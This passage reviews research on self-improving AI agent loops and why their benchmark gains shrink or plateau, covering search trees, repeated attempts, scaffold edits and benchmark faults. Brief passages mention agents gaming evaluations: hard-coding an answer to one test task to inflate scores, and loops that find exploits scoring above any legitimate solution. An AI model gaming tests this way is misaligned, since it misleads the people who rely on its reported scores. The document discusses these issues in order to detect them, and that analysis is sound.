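*Autoresearch in Mixed-Integer Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (Gu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoMIP, a system for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send on each route. AutoMIP first lists five to ten different approaches to a problem. It then builds a tree of experiments, rather than a population, and each node stores its code and results.

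The agent continues from the current node as long as the current approach has promising refinements. When progress stops or an assumption proves wrong, it picks an unused approach at random and looks for an earlier node where that approach could start. It may go back several steps, so it can reuse good code without keeping everything the failed approach added.

The researchers compared AutoMIP with the coding agent Codex on its own, a keep-or-revert loop adapted from Karpathy's, and two evolutionary methods, one of them built on Evolution of Heuristics. For the 60 open problems, success meant beating the best known solution or finding the first valid one. For the 60 hard problems, it meant reaching a known target within an hour.

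| Method | Open problems, 12 hours | Hard problems, 1 hour | Nonlinear problems, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMIP | 31 | 30 | 52 |
| Codex alone | 29 | 29 | 45 |
| Keep-or-revert loop | 25 | 22 | 40 |
| Evolution of Heuristics with a coding agent | 26 | 19 | 29 |
| General evolutionary search | 15 | 15 | 31 |

AutoMIP beat the keep-or-revert loop on every set. Among the open problems, both solved the same 23, AutoMIP solved eight that the loop did not, and the loop solved two that AutoMIP did not. Codex, which had no special search method, also beat the loop on every set. A capable agent may therefore do better when it can decide what to keep than when it has to undo every change that doesn't immediately raise the score.

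AutoMIP's lead over Codex was only two problems on the open set and one on the hard set. The lead was clearer on the nonlinear problems, where AutoMIP solved all 45 that Codex did and seven more. The two evolutionary methods, which keep populations, mostly did worse than the keep-or-revert loop. They differ from it in many other ways, but their results show that keeping a population doesn't always make up for a weaker way of producing candidates.

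Gu and colleagues also tested AutoMIP with parts removed on 20 of the open problems. The full system solved 15, the version without the list of approaches solved 12, and the version without the tree solved 10. Without the tree, the agent could still switch to a new approach, but it could not go back to an earlier state of the code first. With one run per problem, a difference of five is only moderate evidence, but it suggests that a new idea is more useful when the agent can also choose which state of the code to start from.

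## How gains change from round to round

Most evidence about successive rounds comes from records of single runs. The gains in these records usually shrink, and it is hard to find out why. For example, the weakest of Cai and colleagues' eight runs on one contest problem stopped far below the best, but a reader could not have told from its record alone that a higher score was possible.

### Four rounds on 55 software tasks

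Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also used the 55 software tasks from their voting test to measure the gain from each round. The tasks are real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, and a simple coding agent had four rounds to fix each one. The agent ran on the same two Claude models, Sonnet and the weaker Haiku 4.5. In later rounds it received one of three kinds of feedback: no information about its previous attempt, its previous patch, or that patch with a list of the tests that still failed. They ran each combination of task, model and feedback five times, for a total of 1,650 runs. The scaffold never changed, so the experiment measures repeated attempts at a task, not the improvement of an agent.

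After each round, the evaluator ran the project's tests and recorded the share of them that passed. The table shows how much each task's best score so far rose on average, and how many of the runs that had not yet passed improved on their previous attempt.

| Model | Measure | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Average gain | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Sonnet | Average gain | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |
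| Haiku 4.5 | Unfinished runs that improved | 16% | 7% | 9% |
| Sonnet | Unfinished runs that improved | 42% | 36% | 22% |

The gains shrank partly because the average covers all the tasks, and a task that is already solved can't add to it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gains also shrank as a share of the remaining distance to a score of 1. Sonnet finished with an average score of about 0.87, so it must have scored about 0.62 after the first round. It then closed roughly 40% of the remaining distance in round 2, 30% in round 3 and 18% in round 4. Haiku closed about 14%, 6% and 6% in the same rounds.

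The unsolved tasks also get harder, because the agent solves the easy ones first, and this alone can produce such a decline. Suppose an agent works on 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. In every round, it has a 50% chance of solving each remaining easy task and a 5% chance of solving each remaining hard one. On average it solves 27.5 tasks in the first round, 14.9 in the second, 8.5 in the third and 5.3 in the fourth. The share of unsolved tasks that it solves falls from 28% to 11%, even though the agent is just as capable in round 4 as in round 1 and would solve every task given enough rounds.

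Agents without feedback got the same prompt every round and could not build on earlier work, but they did about as well as agents with feedback. Much of the gain may therefore have come from trying again rather than from revising. This evidence is weak because the study would have needed seven to nine times as many tasks to detect differences of the size it observed. The choice of model had a much clearer effect. Sonnet passed all the tests on 71% to 75% of the tasks, and Haiku on 29% to 38%.

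### Programmers slowed down before AI tools too

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues studied 401 working sessions at a software company, in which developers and AI tools wrote code together. A session is a series of commits, or saved changes, less than four hours apart. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the amount of code changed per commit fell as the session went on. On average, each commit changed about 77% as much code as the one before.

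The same measurement on 9,395 sessions from before AI tools gave a factor of 86%. At these rates, the fifth commit changes 35% as much code as the first in a session with AI and 55% as much in one without. Commits get smaller in both kinds of session, probably because people write a rough version first and then polish it.

The amount of changed code is a poor measure of progress, since a one-line fix can matter more than a thousand new lines. But the comparison shows that work can tail off even when no fixed model is involved. *Co-Harness* (2026) gives another example, a system that both improves its scaffold and trains its model. Its average gain still fell from 15.0 percentage points in the first round to 5.4 in the second.

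That paper attributes one plateau to the model's limits. In the second round, an 8-billion-parameter model rose only from 84.0% to 84.7% on a mathematics competition, while a 32-billion-parameter model gained 2.0 points. The 1.3-point difference between those gains, on a test of 30 questions, is too small to show that the smaller model had reached its limit.

### Plateaus that end

A loop may also gain in jumps. *Parthenon Law* (2026) describes a system that builds scaffolds for legal work. On its ten hardest tasks, the best accuracy so far rose from 45.3% to 55.8% in a few steps separated by flat stretches, while individual candidates' scores went up and down by several points. The jumps came when an edit added a missing check or procedure. Some of the rise may be luck, because the best score so far can never fall.

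Jumps make it difficult to say when a loop has finished. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), which describes a loop that retrains its model, gives an exact rule. It divides each improvement by the amount of training data added, smooths the result, and declares a plateau at step *t* if

max(MR<sub>t−w+1</sub>, …, MR<sub>t</sub>) < ε

where MR is the smoothed gain, *w* is the number of recent steps it considers and ε is a small threshold. With a short window, the same kind of rule would have declared a plateau between two of the jumps in the legal system. It detects that recent gains are small, but not that later ones will be.

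A strong model can also plateau early. In *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a comparison on engineering problems, Claude Opus 4.6 made its last improvement earlier than GPT-OSS-120B when both ran in ShinkaEvolve, but Claude had the better average rank. A model that finds a good solution right away has less left to improve, and a long series of gains may only mean that the run started with a poor solution.

### Agents that meet each task once

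All these loops can retry a task. Yusen Hu's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), studies agents that attempt each task only once, as deployed agents often must when their actions have lasting consequences. Such an agent can improve only if what it learns from one task helps it with later ones.

Hu started from ACE, short for *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which keeps the model's weights fixed and writes a playbook of strategies for the agent to read before each task. After a task, the system reviews what happened and makes small additions to the playbook. *Agentic Context Engineering* found that repeatedly rewriting the whole text gradually erases details, so the system avoids doing so. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, ACE with a smaller open model matched the leading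 production agent on average.

In ACE, the agent's playbook grows from task to task. Hu asked whether the optimizer, which writes the playbook, could also improve. Two versions of the system gave the optimizer a lasting memory, and in one of them it first built up experience by retrying tasks offline. If improvement compounds, a more experienced optimizer should write better playbooks. Neither version reliably beat its counterpart without the memory. With a smaller model, the optimizer with memory wrote a much longer playbook and the agent did worse, possibly because nobody had pruned the playbook.

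AppWorld's tasks are similar and use the same interfaces, so an ordinary playbook may already contain most of the lessons that carry over between them. Hu then tried ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied tasks, and found no consistent advantage over agents that did not adapt.

Hu built an automated audit to see what the agents could have learned from their failures, and applied it to 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed. The audit compared the agents' actions with the benchmark's internal files. It found benchmark problems in all 74 tasks, but evidence of agent mistakes in only 35. In the other 39, an agent that took its low score as a sign of its own error would have added a useless or harmful lesson to its playbook.

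The automated audit found a fault in every task, so it may be reporting faults that aren't real. Hu also chose tasks with many failures, so the results don't show how common faults are in the rest of Toolathlon. Hu doesn't claim that the faults explain why ACE failed to help there. But they could stop a loop from improving, even if its model could do better, by giving it false information to learn from.

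### A thousand experiments on one scaffold

Henry Pan reports a similar difficulty in *What 1k Harness Experiments Taught Me About Self-Improving Agents* (2026). One language model, the "Improvement Agent", edited the scaffold that another model used to solve command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. The Improvement Agent could make a meaningful one-time change, but Pan found it hard to get such changes to build on one another without human supervision. Commenting on the post as megadragon9, Pan attributes this mostly to the system for running experiments, which needs a way to decide which improvements are safe to build on.

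The early experiments used four or five tasks, and later ones used 12 to 14 with repeated runs. With five tasks, hard-coding the answer to one raises the score by 20 percentage points without helping on the others. With 14 tasks, it still adds 7 points, more than most general improvements are likely to add.

Small test sets become a bigger problem as gains shrink. Suppose an agent passes half of its task runs, and the loop accepts a new version only if it leads by at least twice the standard error. The loop can confirm a true gain of 20 points with about 50 runs of each version, but it needs about 2,200 for a gain of 3 points. If the testing budget stays the same, the loop will lose the ability to detect improvements well before the model stops proposing them. The agent's score then levels off, or drifts as the loop accepts edits that scored well by chance.

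### Scaffold changes that held up on new tasks

Other loops have found changes that survived stricter tests. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SoL-Pi*, set out to make a coding scaffold called Pi cheaper to run without losing much ability. A research agent read Pi's logs and proposed 152 directions for change. The search tried selected ideas on 535 tasks, in more than 3,000 runs, and then froze each promising change before testing it on a separate benchmark, EdgeBench. If a change failed there, the researchers dropped it and did not let the search see the result. Four changes survived:

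- **Action Fusion** lets the agent edit a file and run a command in one request.
- **Online Context Compact** shortens the conversation after a step of the plan if the expected saving exceeds the cost.
- **ObservationPack** replaces a long tool output with a short excerpt after two requests, and lets the agent retrieve the rest.
- **Evidence-Preserving Reducer** has a cheaper model condense test logs, and checks its quotations against the original.

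The search used only GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers then tried the same changes with Claude Opus 5.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol: score | Cost | Opus 5: score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | 44.8 | $1,339 | 44.8 | $1,741 |
| Pi with Action Fusion | 46.7 | $1,235 | 50.5 | $1,605 |
| Pi with Online Context Compact | 42.0 | $935 | 49.2 | $1,537 |
| Pi with Evidence-Preserving Reducer | 44.6 | $1,200 | 43.4 | $1,456 |
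| Pi with ObservationPack | 47.2 | $1,271 | 47.0 | $1,176 |
| All four changes | 42.0 | $894 | 42.2 | $1,158 |

Together, the changes cut the cost by about a third with both models, which is good evidence that a loop can find savings that carry over. If the effects of the four changes on Opus 5 added up, the full set would score 11 points more than Pi, but it scored 2.5 points less. Changes that help separately may therefore not help together. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the full set solved 15 and Pi solved 18. These results don't show that ability had reached a limit, because the search was for savings and allowed small losses in score. The EdgeBench averages also include 11 tasks that the researchers had used to accept or reject changes.

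Savings could also compound, because if experiments cost a third less, the same money pays for one and a half times as many in the next cycle. Liu and colleagues plan to use the cheaper scaffold to run more experiments, but they call compounding a long-term vision and do not claim to have shown it.

Two other studies suggest that even strong fixed models can still gain from better scaffolds. In *Self-Harness* (2026), three models each improved on three benchmarks, both on the tasks that guided the edits and on held-out tasks. The largest rise was from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld. The system checked both sets of tasks before accepting an edit, so the held-out tasks probably influenced the selection too. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports gains of 5.6 to 9.2 points for six frontier models that edited their own scaffolds. These are totals for a whole search, so they don't show how much another round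 would add.

### Letting the model design the process

In most loops, people decide how the model gathers evidence, which edits it may make and when it stops. Xue and Yang (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether a strong model does better if it makes these decisions itself. A target model with fixed weights solves tasks with the help of a skill, which is a written set of instructions, and an optimizer model improves the skill. They compared three procedures:

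- **SkillOpt** goes through fixed stages, makes small edits and keeps an edit only if it raises the validation score. This is a best-so-far rule.
- **GEPA** keeps a pool of skills and chooses parents from it.
- **Open-Ended Optimization (OEO)** lets the optimizer decide what to examine, what to rewrite and when to stop. Each revision replaces the current skill whatever its score, but the optimizer can return any saved version at the end.

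With GPT-5.5 as the optimizer, OEO beat SkillOpt in seven of eight settings and tied in the other. It beat GEPA in five of six and lost the sixth by 0.21 percentage points. The largest lead came on LiveMath, a set of mathematics problems, with GPT-5.5 improving its own skill. OEO raised the score from 38.7% to 68.5%, while SkillOpt reached 50.0% and GEPA 40.3%. Each result comes from one run, and the procedures differ in many ways besides the choice of parent. Still, a strong optimizer can undo a bad edit by itself, and continuing from the newest version did no obvious harm here, although the same rule did badly in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

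Weaker optimizers did not manage as well. In the next comparison, the target was always Qwen3.5-4B, and only the optimizer changed.

| Optimizer | LiveMath, OEO | LiveMath, SkillOpt | SearchQA, OEO | SearchQA, SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting skill) | 30.6% | 30.6% | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | failed to run | 55.6% | failed to run | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 71.6% |
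| GPT-5.5 | 65.3% | 61.3% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The medium-sized optimizer did better with SkillOpt's fixed steps than with OEO, and the smallest could not produce any valid actions under OEO. The medium optimizer's worse result under OEO may be partly due to its budget, which Xue and Yang capped at what GPT-5.5 had used, while SkillOpt kept its full allowance.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues take this pattern as support for their ceiling, because they argue that a better scaffold helps only as far as the fixed model allows. But the target model had the same weights in every row. Under OEO, its LiveMath score stopped at 49.2% with one optimizer and reached 65.3% with another, so the search, not the target model, limited the lower score. When the small model optimised its own skill, it reached only 55.6%, so it could evidently use better instructions than it had written for itself.

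### Three explanations of a plateau

A score can stop rising because the model has reached its limit, because the search no longer finds improvements that exist, or because the benchmark can't measure them. The benchmark may be nearly saturated or contain broken tasks, or the loop may have found an exploit that scores higher than any legitimate solution.

Checking the benchmark first makes sense because it takes the least work. Before their main experiment, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran the known correct patches through their own scoring program, and the patches failed on 23 of the first 50 tasks. Without this check, even a perfect agent would have stopped at 54%, and the plateau would have looked like a limit of the models. They repaired the scoring program and replaced the tasks it still couldn't handle.

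A correct scoring program can still be too easy to satisfy. A researcher can test for this by running versions saved before and during the plateau on new, harder tasks. If the later versions do better on these tasks, the old benchmark was saturated. If the versions improved only on the old tasks, the loop was probably fitting or exploiting the benchmark. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* builds a similar check into the loop. When the loop detects a plateau, it first examines failures in more detail, then moves on to harder tasks, and finally to related ones.

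If the plateau persists on a sound benchmark, a researcher can test whether the search is the cause by improving it while leaving the model that does the tasks unchanged. The new search might clear the conversation to escape an idea basin, start from other versions, test candidates more often or use a stronger editor. A higher score then shows that the old search was limiting the gains, as changing the optimizer showed for Qwen3.5-4B.

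To separate the explanations, an experiment has to replace the task model and the model that writes the edits one at a time. If the same model fills both roles, a stronger replacement would both use the scaffold better and search better, so the score would probably rise under either explanation.

| Check after the score levels off | Limit of the model | Limit of the search | Saturated benchmark | Exploited benchmark |
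|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better search, same task model | No rise | Rise | Little or no rise | Any rise comes from the exploit |
| Saved versions on new, harder tasks | Later versions no better | Later versions no better | Later versions better | Gains disappear |
| Stronger task model, same scaffold | Rise | May rise | Little or no rise | Score may not reflect ability |

If even one search scores above a plateau with the same model, the plateau was not the model's limit. We can conclude that a plateau probably is the limit only if several quite different searches, including some with stronger editors, stop near the same score, and a stronger task model then solves the remaining tasks with the same scaffold. The stronger model's success would show that the tasks are solvable and that the scaffold is good enough for another model. All this evidence would make a model limit likely but would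 not prove it.
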